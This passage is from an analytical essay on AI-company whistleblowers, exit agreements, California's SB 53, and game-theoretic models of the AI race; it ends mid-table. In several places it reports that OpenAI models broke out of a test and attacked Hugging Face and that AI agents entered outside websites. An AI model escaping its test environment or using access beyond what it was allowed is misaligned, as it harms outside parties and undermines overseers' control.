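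Executives at both companies also argued that safety and capability need not conflict. Nolan reports their claim that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be more severe when they don't. Rarer failures can still do more damage overall if each one is severe enough. For example, if an older model departs from its instructions once in 1,000 tasks and does $100 of damage each time, the expected damage is 10 cents per task. If a newer model does so only once in 10,000 tasks but causes $10,000 of damage each time because it can do more, the expected damage is $1 per task.

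These numbers are invented, and the real ones could favour the companies. But a better average is not enough to show that a model is safer overall. The models that attacked Hugging Face were among OpenAI's most capable at the time. Their capability did not prevent a serious failure and probably made it possible. The claim also has little bearing on superintelligence, whose work people may be unable to judge.

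### Why Coxon's warning reached so many people

Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's in 2024 had received 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and Sharma's had received about 1 million in its first 48 hours. ABC7 wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, but that number is probably too high, because one person can view a post several times.

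The warnings probably spread partly because current employees supported them. A company can suggest that a former employee who criticises it is bitter or no longer well informed, but that is harder when the head of the relevant team replies "Jacob is correct". Staff also had a reason to speak up early, as some told CNN that they would lose bargaining power as AI became able to do their jobs.

Politicians responded quickly too. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a law against superintelligent models. The Trump administration still opposed restraints on AI development, and the president stressed the importance of beating China.

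Lichtenberg mainly credits the timing. Public opinion had turned against the data centres that AI depends on in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People who already distrusted the industry may have been readier to listen to Coxon, though worrying about electricity rates is different from fearing extinction. Sharma's post appeared just as opinion was turning and spread far less, but it was also vaguer, so the comparison does not show how much timing mattered.

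Chance may also have played a part. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. Hubinger was probably not just repeating what others said, since he had signed the July letter six weeks earlier and alignment was his own field. It is harder to tell how many of the dozens who joined in later had long held the same view and how many were swayed by hearing it repeated.

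## How much weight does insider testimony deserve?

An employee who leaves an AI company with a public warning usually both describes what happened there and predicts what AI will do to the world. Insiders have much more authority on events they witnessed, such as how many chips a team received or whether a manager skipped a safety review, than on the future.

### Observations and forecasts

Mira Murati testified under oath that Sam Altman had misled her about a safety review. She was reporting an observation, because she had heard him herself, and the lawyers he cited could have contradicted her. Outsiders had almost no other way to find out.

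Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the actual weather hundreds of times a year, but nobody has a track record at forecasting extinction. Insiders do have some useful private knowledge, since they see models before the public does, and those who work on alignment know how often their methods fail. But whether AI causes extinction also depends on how governments, rival companies and the AI systems themselves would behave in a situation that has never arisen.

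Suppose an insider puts the chance of superintelligence within a decade at 50%, the chance that it would be misaligned at 40%, and the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone at 50%. Multiplying these gives 10%. An outsider might defer to the insider on the first two numbers, where inside knowledge helps, but put the last at 5%. The outsider's result would then be 1%, a tenth of the insider's.

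### What one resignation shows

Large companies will produce some alarming resignations however they behave. Imagine a careful firm with 3,000 employees, each of whom has a 0.1% chance per year of resigning with a public safety warning. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one such resignation is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

where *p* is each employee's chance and *n* is the number of employees. At a careless firm of the same size, where the chance is 0.5% per person, at least one warning is nearly certain. The careful firm should expect three warnings a year and the careless one fifteen.

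| Warnings in a year | Chance at the careful firm | Chance at the careless firm | Times likelier at the careless firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 95% | Almost 100% | 1.05 |
| At least 5 | 18% | 99.9% | 5.4 |
| At least 10 | 0.1% | 93% | About 850 |

Someone who thinks a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then learns only that it has had at least one such resignation, should raise their estimate that it is careless from 50% to 51%. Ten such resignations would be very strong evidence of carelessness.

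Real employees don't decide independently, however. One resignation can encourage another, so ten warnings in a month may be much weaker evidence than the table suggests. Companies also differ in whom they hire. Anthropic recruits many people who already worry about AI, and they may be more willing to resign over it even if the company is more careful than its rivals. Counting warnings is therefore a poor way to compare the two companies.

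An insider's warning deserves more weight when it is detailed and comes from someone with direct knowledge. When the person who leads alignment research says there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing work he is responsible for. A claim that a chief executive misled a colleague about a particular review is even stronger evidence, because it names people who could deny it. A complaint that "the company has lost its way" could be true, but it deserves less weight because it is hard to imagine what would disprove it.

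In this example, silence would be more informative than a single warning, provided people are free to speak. The careful firm has a 5% chance of a year without warnings, while the careless firm has about one chance in three million. But if the careless firm persuaded 95% of its would-be critics to sign away their right to criticise it, its chance of a year without warnings would rise to almost half, and it would look better than the careful firm.

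### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. According to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the document and is quoted in Futurism, the ban lasted for the rest of their lives, and they were forbidden even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned.

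The pressure on OpenAI employees began with the paperwork they signed when they joined. It required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or forfeit their equity, which OpenAI called units. Few people paid attention to this requirement because it sounded like a routine promise not to sue, and they learned what else the release contained when they resigned.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. This put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), and he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His willingness to lose it is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right about AGI, since sincere people often make bad forecasts.

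Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. He also apologised for the clause, writing that he had not known this was happening and should have. Days later, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* describes, leaked documents showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. He may not have read the clause before signing, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

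OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism. Ordinary confidentiality obligations remained, so Kokotajlo was still bound by what he had signed when he joined. Former staff can now criticise OpenAI but often can't reveal the details that would let others check the criticism, so someone who gives a vague warning may know more than they can disclose.

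In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms stopped them from speaking about the risks they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because most protect people who report illegal activity, and building a dangerous AI system was not illegal.

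### Whistleblower protection

California has since dealt with part of that problem. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Because these are now legal duties, any employee who reasonably believes their company has broken one can report it to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate.

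The law's protection is narrower for dangers that don't involve a breach. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law then covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that phrase. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the California Labor Code's *§ 1107* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

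Applied to some hypothetical reports to California's attorney general, these rules give roughly the following results.

| What the employee reports | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
|---|---|
| The company skipped a review that its published framework requires | Yes, whatever the employee's job |
| The company lied to the public about a catastrophic risk | Yes, whatever the employee's job |
| The next model could escape and do $2 billion of damage | Yes, if managing such risks is part of the job |
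| The next model could escape and do $500 million of damage | Probably not |
| The safety team has too few chips | Probably not, unless the framework promised them |

An employee can also report to a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the board every quarter about the reports it receives. SB 53 does not protect posting on X, so it is unclear whether the law would have helped Jacob Coxon, even if his job in pretraining had qualified.

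The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) notes that employers may not adopt or enforce a contract that stops employees from making protected reports. An agreement like OpenAI's could therefore no longer block a report to the attorney general, though a company might still try to pay people not to speak publicly.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed SB 53. One amendment removed protections for contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is a serious gap because developers often hire contractors to attack their models and look for faults. The state can also fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which would hardly deter one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat because it can lead to damages and a court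 order, and SB 53 shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer.

SB 53 lets any employee report a broken safety promise, so "illusion" is too harsh a word for it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that the law has also inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In August 2026 there was still no federal law written for AI employees. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone in the industry who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such protections, consider it the best proposal so far.

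### The three researchers OpenAI fired

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). In an open letter to OpenAI's leaders, the three said they did not believe their contact with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that they think OpenAI punished them for being outspoken.

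*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, gives more details. Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside groups investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which a technical error had left accessible to her, and reported the incident within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

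Both sides agree that the dismissals concerned the handling of information, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was why they were dismissed. OpenAI has not published its evidence and may have legitimate reasons not to, such as protecting other people's privacy. Until a court or an independent investigator examines that evidence, the charge of retaliation is plausible but unproven. Even if Balesni's account is right, SB 53 might not protect him, because its protections do not cover reports to outside safety organisations.

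### Motives on both sides

People who stay at a frontier developer own shares whose value depends on its success. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority and "the incentives that the people are under" shape what a company considers a reasonable view. People who leave have interests too. Ilya Sutskever founded a competitor, Jan Leike joined one, and Murati now runs another, Thinking Machines Lab. Others went on to write about AI risk or campaign for regulation, and a dramatic resignation can help with either.

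These interests matter most where a claim depends on the speaker's judgment. Murati could gain if customers distrusted OpenAI, but she would have risked prosecution by inventing a conversation. Elon Musk had the plainest conflict because, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* points out, he stood to benefit by hindering a competitor of xAI. His lawyers also helped choose what the jury heard. Piedmont Exedra reports that on the day Rosie Campbell testified, all three witnesses suggested that OpenAI was not fulfilling its mission. Musk's side had called Campbell and paid one of the other two, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

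Some critics suspect that ideology motivates insiders' warnings more than money does. They note that many researchers and organisations concerned with extinction have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and gives much attention to threats to humanity's survival. People in the movement read the same arguments and may reach the same conclusion together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. This concern applies mainly to their forecasts, and less to factual reports such as how many chips a company has.

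Critics also say that talk of doom advertises the product, because a technology that could end the world must be very powerful. In a scholarly version of this argument, Belsunces Gonçalves says that speaking of existential risk lets investors and technologists present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty and themselves as the right people to guide humanity's future. The worry seems fair when applied to executives who warn that a technology is terribly dangerous and then ask for money to build it first.

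The theory that warnings about AI are a form of advertising fits the departing employees less well. Investors might be attracted by a claim that a company's AI is dangerously powerful, but not by a claim that its managers skip safety reviews. OpenAI also used its critics' shares to keep them quiet, which it is unlikely to have done if it regarded them as free advertising. Nor can the theory show whether the danger is real, since a company could profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one.

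Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Evan Hubinger, for example, wrote that his employer had no plan for superintelligence. This did not help the company sell anything, although it may have helped its reputation for honesty.

### Which allegations have been confirmed?

Documents, sworn testimony and company admissions support the main allegations to very different degrees.

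| Allegation | Best evidence | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity | Leaked documents, Altman's apology and OpenAI's letter to former staff | How much Altman knew |
| OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's own technical report | How serious the incident was under OpenAI's safety framework |
| OpenAI closed its long-term safety teams | OpenAI's own reorganisations and Campbell's testimony | Whether other teams took over enough of the work |
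| Altman gave false assurances that a model could skip the safety board | Sworn testimony from Murati and former director Tasha McCauley | No court has ruled on it |
| The Superalignment team got far less than 20% of computing power | Anonymous sources, and Leike's public complaint of a shortage | How OpenAI meant to count the 20% |
| OpenAI fired three researchers for being outspoken about safety | The researchers' own accounts | OpenAI denies it |

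The wider complaint that Altman was not always honest comes from several insiders. When the board dismissed him in 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. These witnesses had worked together and discussed Altman at the time, so their accounts are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger evidence than the word of one disappointed employee.

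News outlets can misreport even sworn testimony. Khaleej Times reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government reports that she used those words about Musk. Both report that she questioned Altman's truthfulness.

OpenAI has also admitted being slow to disclose incidents. Koch lists further cases in which its AI agents got into outside websites, including an Australian Medicare site and sites of US government agencies. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman's admission was mild: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Critics inside a company are most useful when the company doesn't report its own failures promptly.

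### Surveys and sceptics

No document can confirm a forecast of extinction, but surveys show how unusual such a forecast is among experts. In the best known, AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher gave extinction a 5% chance. Its organisers wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (about 17%) answered. People with strong feelings about AI risk may have been more likely to reply, and nobody knows what the other 83% thought. The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT.

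It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the answers don't correspond exactly to Hubinger's estimate, which was about AI killing everyone.

As Nolan notes, the typical answer doubled to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. The two answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Such a large shift from a change in wording suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. There is little reason to think that an insider's 10% is much more precise.

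Hubinger's worry is hard to dismiss as peculiar to Anthropic, because researchers with no connection to the company gave numbers of the same order in the survey years earlier. Their agreement shows that the concern is common in the field, but not that it is correct, since many of them may have relied on the same few arguments.

Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who in 2024 thought such fears were overhyped, also argued that AI could help with what they considered the true threats to humanity, such as climate change and future pandemics. An estimate of the extinction risk from AI doesn't include that benefit. If AI added a 5% risk of extinction but removed a 1% risk from pandemics, the net increase would be about 4 percentage points. The benefit would cancel the danger only if the other threats were about as likely as AI to wipe out humanity and AI removed nearly all of that risk. The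 critics' case therefore still depends on an AI catastrophe being very unlikely, and they have no better record of forecasting one than the insiders do.

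## Why do people who fear AGI keep building it?

Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, yet he works for a company that is building more powerful AI. Pay and curiosity no doubt keep some people in such jobs, but someone who sincerely fears AI could also accept an argument for continuing to build it. That argument rests on race dynamics, the competitive pressure to cut corners that Steven Adler blamed when he left OpenAI.

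### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and some maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

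Only the winner's caution affects the outcome, so a very careful team that comes second does not make anyone safer. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

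Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing course alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same *s*, and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount. Per unit trimmed, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning safely instead of letting a rival do so is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, it adds a unit of risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The temptation disappears when the two sides balance:

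$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If this exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. They choose less safety when there are more teams or more enmity between them. They choose more when μ is higher, because skill then matters more relative to corner-cutting.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

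The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning the gap between the best and worst possible teams counts twice as much as the gap between full precautions and none.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
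| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so the direction of each change matters more than its size. The modellers were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to drop precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect.

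Extra teams usually increase the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. In most cases, Armstrong and colleagues would still rather see teams merge. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and help it would have had much the same effect as a merger.

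*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the same risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when the firms can't see each other's capabilities, which seems to contradict the 2013 result about information. The likely explanation is that the teams in the 2013 model have no agreement to keep, while firms trying to hold each other to a slower pace need to see whether one of them is speeding up.

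The 2013 model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which every precaution reduces a developer's chance of winning. Real developers release model after model, copy each other's safety methods and sometimes win customers by being careful. The incentive to cut corners is therefore probably weaker than the formulas imply, but it remains.

### A game with two firms

A simpler invented game shows how two firms that both dread a catastrophe can still choose to risk one. Each firm values winning safely at 100, a safe win by its rival at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. A careful winner carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a fast one 20%. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A firm that goes fast alone wins 90% of the time, so its expected payoff is

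$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 100 \;+\; 0.1 \times 0.95 \times 40 = 75.8$$

The other payoffs follow in the same way. The last column repeats the game with a rival's safe win worth 80 instead of 40.

| This firm | Its rival | Risk of catastrophe | This firm's payoff (rival's safe win worth 40) | This firm's payoff (rival's safe win worth 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 66.5 | 85.5 |
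| Fast | Careful | 18.5% | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| Careful | Fast | 18.5% | 38.3 | 67.1 |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | 56 | 72 |

When a firm values a rival's safe win at 40, it does better by going fast whatever the rival does. It gets 75.8 rather than 66.5 if the rival is careful, and 56 rather than 38.3 if the rival is fast. So both firms go fast, even though both understand the danger. Each gets 56 when both could have had 66.5 by being careful, and the risk of catastrophe is four times as high as it needed to be.

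At 80, mutual caution becomes stable, because a firm that rushes while its rival is careful gets 79.6 instead of 85.5. Mutual haste is also stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. On these numbers, a firm should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that its rival will be careful too.

Distrust of rivals therefore explains much of why firms choose speed, and it comes in two forms. A firm may think that its rival would misuse a safe AI, which is why it values the rival's win at only 40. Or it may doubt that the rival's caution reduces the risk by much. Suppose a firm values the rival's safe win at 80 but believes that the rival's careful work still carries a 30% risk. Caution then has an expected value of 75.5 and speed 77.6, so the firm again chooses speed.

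Greater danger can have the opposite effect. If a fast winner carried a 40% risk, going fast alone would yield only 57.8, even if a rival's win were again worth 40, and mutual caution would be stable. But firms will be cautious for this reason only if they believe the risk is that high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

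### "Better us than them"

Many people who fear AGI but build it anyway believe it is better that they do it than someone worse. The argument needs four premises:

1. AGI will come whether or not our firm builds it.
2. Our firm is safer than its rivals.
3. Leading the field gives us influence over safety and policy.
4. Our taking part does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

Anthropic has made this case more fully than any other developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set it out in two essays in autumn 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and attacked this reasoning.

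Some people who fear AGI keep building it because they believe it will come anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable.

Every company can justify continuing by pointing to the others, so the belief helps make itself true. Coxon had warned researchers against this fatalism. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, replies that this is technology "we are choosing to build". Amodei can answer that no single company decides for all of them, and if Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would carry on.

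That answer is right about one firm acting alone, but it doesn't show that the leading firms couldn't slow down together. The premise also conflates two predictions, that somebody will build AGI eventually and that somebody will build it at about the present pace. The first is much easier to believe. The case for pacing AI, which Amodei now makes himself, depends on the second being false.

**Our firm is safer.** Anthropic can point to commitments it has made without waiting for its rivals. In September it promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. In November it said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on improving later models.

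Yet Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy AGI morally, and these claims can't all be true. Outsiders should expect employees to overrate their own company, because they know its good intentions firsthand and its rivals' mostly through gossip. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, thinks the company was partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

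One company could still be the safest even if they all claim to be, but that may not make it safe enough. If Anthropic's approach carried a 15% risk of catastrophe and everyone else's carried 20%, Anthropic would be the safest company but still a terrible bet. Coxon's complaint that neither of his employers was acting responsibly could therefore be true even if one was better than the other.

**Leading the field brings influence.** Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic attracts staff by adopting responsible practices, and rivals copy those practices to compete for them. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He adds that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, but still exists when it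 doesn't.

About two and a half hours after Amodei published his September essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, according to the Chinese technology news site Huxiu (*AI前沿实验室达成减速共识 奥特曼同意阿莫迪呼吁 马斯克哈萨比斯附议*, 2026). OpenAI was under heavy pressure after Hugging Face and might have done something similar anyway, but the timing suggests that Anthropic's move influenced OpenAI's decision.

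It is less clear that influence requires building frontier models. Altman and Amodei both addressed the UN Security Council in September, but so did Bengio, who doesn't run a frontier developer. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told members that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. METR isn't a frontier developer either, and Amodei named it as the kind of evaluator he wants to let in. Companies do have one kind of influence that outsiders lack. They can show that a safety practice works on a leading model without ruining the business.

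**Taking part doesn't speed up the race too much.** Anthropic concedes more on this premise than on the others. Amodei writes that there is "a real tension" because "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the company has surely made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record supports the strategy.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose the winner of the race would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if one careful firm stayed out. The careful firm joins and has a 50% chance of winning, and it would carry a 10% risk if it won.

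| Effect of the careful firm's entry | Its own risk | Rivals' risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurries | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Rivals hurry a lot | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone hurries a little | 15% | 25% | 20% |

The last two rows show no gain, even though the firm is still much safer than its competitors. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. If Coxon is right about Anthropic's part in starting the latest race, the first row overstates the gain.

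Amodei's best reply is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what goes wrong. This is a good reason for somebody to have built such models before trying to align them, but a weaker one for building them as fast as the industry did, since researchers can learn from a model only as fast as they can study it.

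The third and fourth premises are also in tension. The race to the top depends on rivals responding strongly to what Anthropic does. If they copy its safety practices to compete for staff, they probably also speed up when it releases a better model. Anthropic could believe that it greatly influences rivals' safety practices but has little effect on their speed, but it would need evidence for that difference.

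Competition with China changes the argument less than it first appears to, because who wins matters only if the system is safe. If it is safe, someone who fears authoritarian control of AI has good reason to value an American company's win much more than a Chinese one's. Bengio rejects the argument from China because he thinks neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build such systems safely. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise, but the people making that judgement would already have spent years and a great deal of money on the belief that it is possible.

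### Should safety researchers leave?

On 8 October 2026 Bengio asked safety-minded staff at the frontier developers to leave, in an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had long dismissed warnings about AI himself, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not doing enough to slow the race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model.

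Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he runs, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it lacked time and people. His interest in hiring doesn't make his advice wrong, and LawZero gave the people he addressed another place to work.

Benton describes the dilemma of the colleagues he left behind. If they stop, less conscientious people may replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. This applies the "better us than them" argument to a single job, which changes how plausible its premises are.

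The claim that AGI "will happen anyway" is truer for individuals than for companies, because a company can replace an employee more easily than the world can replace one of its few frontier developers. But a researcher who is easy to replace makes little difference by staying or leaving, so to justify staying, researchers have to believe that they are hard to replace. In that case, their work probably also helps the company in other ways, such as releasing its next model sooner.

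How much an employee's work speeds up the race depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, which directly makes models more capable, so he would have found it hard to argue that his work did not contribute. Someone who investigates incidents or looks for hidden flaws has a much better case. Many alignment researchers fall in between, because a model that reliably does what people intend is both safer and easier to sell.

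Staff who stay may also have influence they would lose by leaving. Hubinger had such influence when he backed Coxon. But if the three researchers OpenAI fired in October are right about why they were fired, this influence lasts only as long as an employer tolerates it.

The evidence on whether resignations slow AGI development is mixed. About half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff left in 2024, and the company kept building, probably with less internal resistance. In 2026 Altman and Amodei both called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation, but the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed them, so his resignation can't fully explain their calls. A public resignation seems to do more good than a quiet one, at least when colleagues who stay are free to confirm the claims made in it.

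Benton chose a third option and joined METR. He thinks there will be no political will to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing. An embedded evaluator could have something close to an employee's access without making the company's models more capable. For people who can get such a job, that looks like a better choice than staying or leaving, though few of these jobs exist so far and they depend on companies granting access.

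### Can the developers slow down together?

Coxon thought that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. In the two-firm game, a warning shot raises each firm's estimate of the risk, which makes going fast less attractive.

Altman's remarks that month fit this idea. He told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other developers, according to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. He told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*.

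Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the whole sequence took nine hours. Huxiu reports that Mark Zuckerberg did not join them, because he thought any policy that delayed American models would hand the lead to foreign competitors.

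Publicly agreeing on a slowdown is easy, but several obstacles make it hard to carry out. One is competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, since cartels do this to raise prices. Benton says companies that jointly held back would risk antitrust liability. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants a waiver from the US government and notes that there is nobody to ask for one in Europe.

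The government's response helped only a little. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In the two-firm game, a firm that expects its rival to be careful still gains 9.3 points by going fast, so only a larger penalty would keep it careful. A voluntary accord imposes no such penalty unless breaking it would badly damage a company's reputation.

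It is also unclear what slowing down would involve in practice. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means." Anthropic gave some figures on 30 November, described in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Besides the 14-day wait, the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one.

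Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might lie between the point when self-improvement takes off and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

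| Wait per model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's own rule | 84 days |
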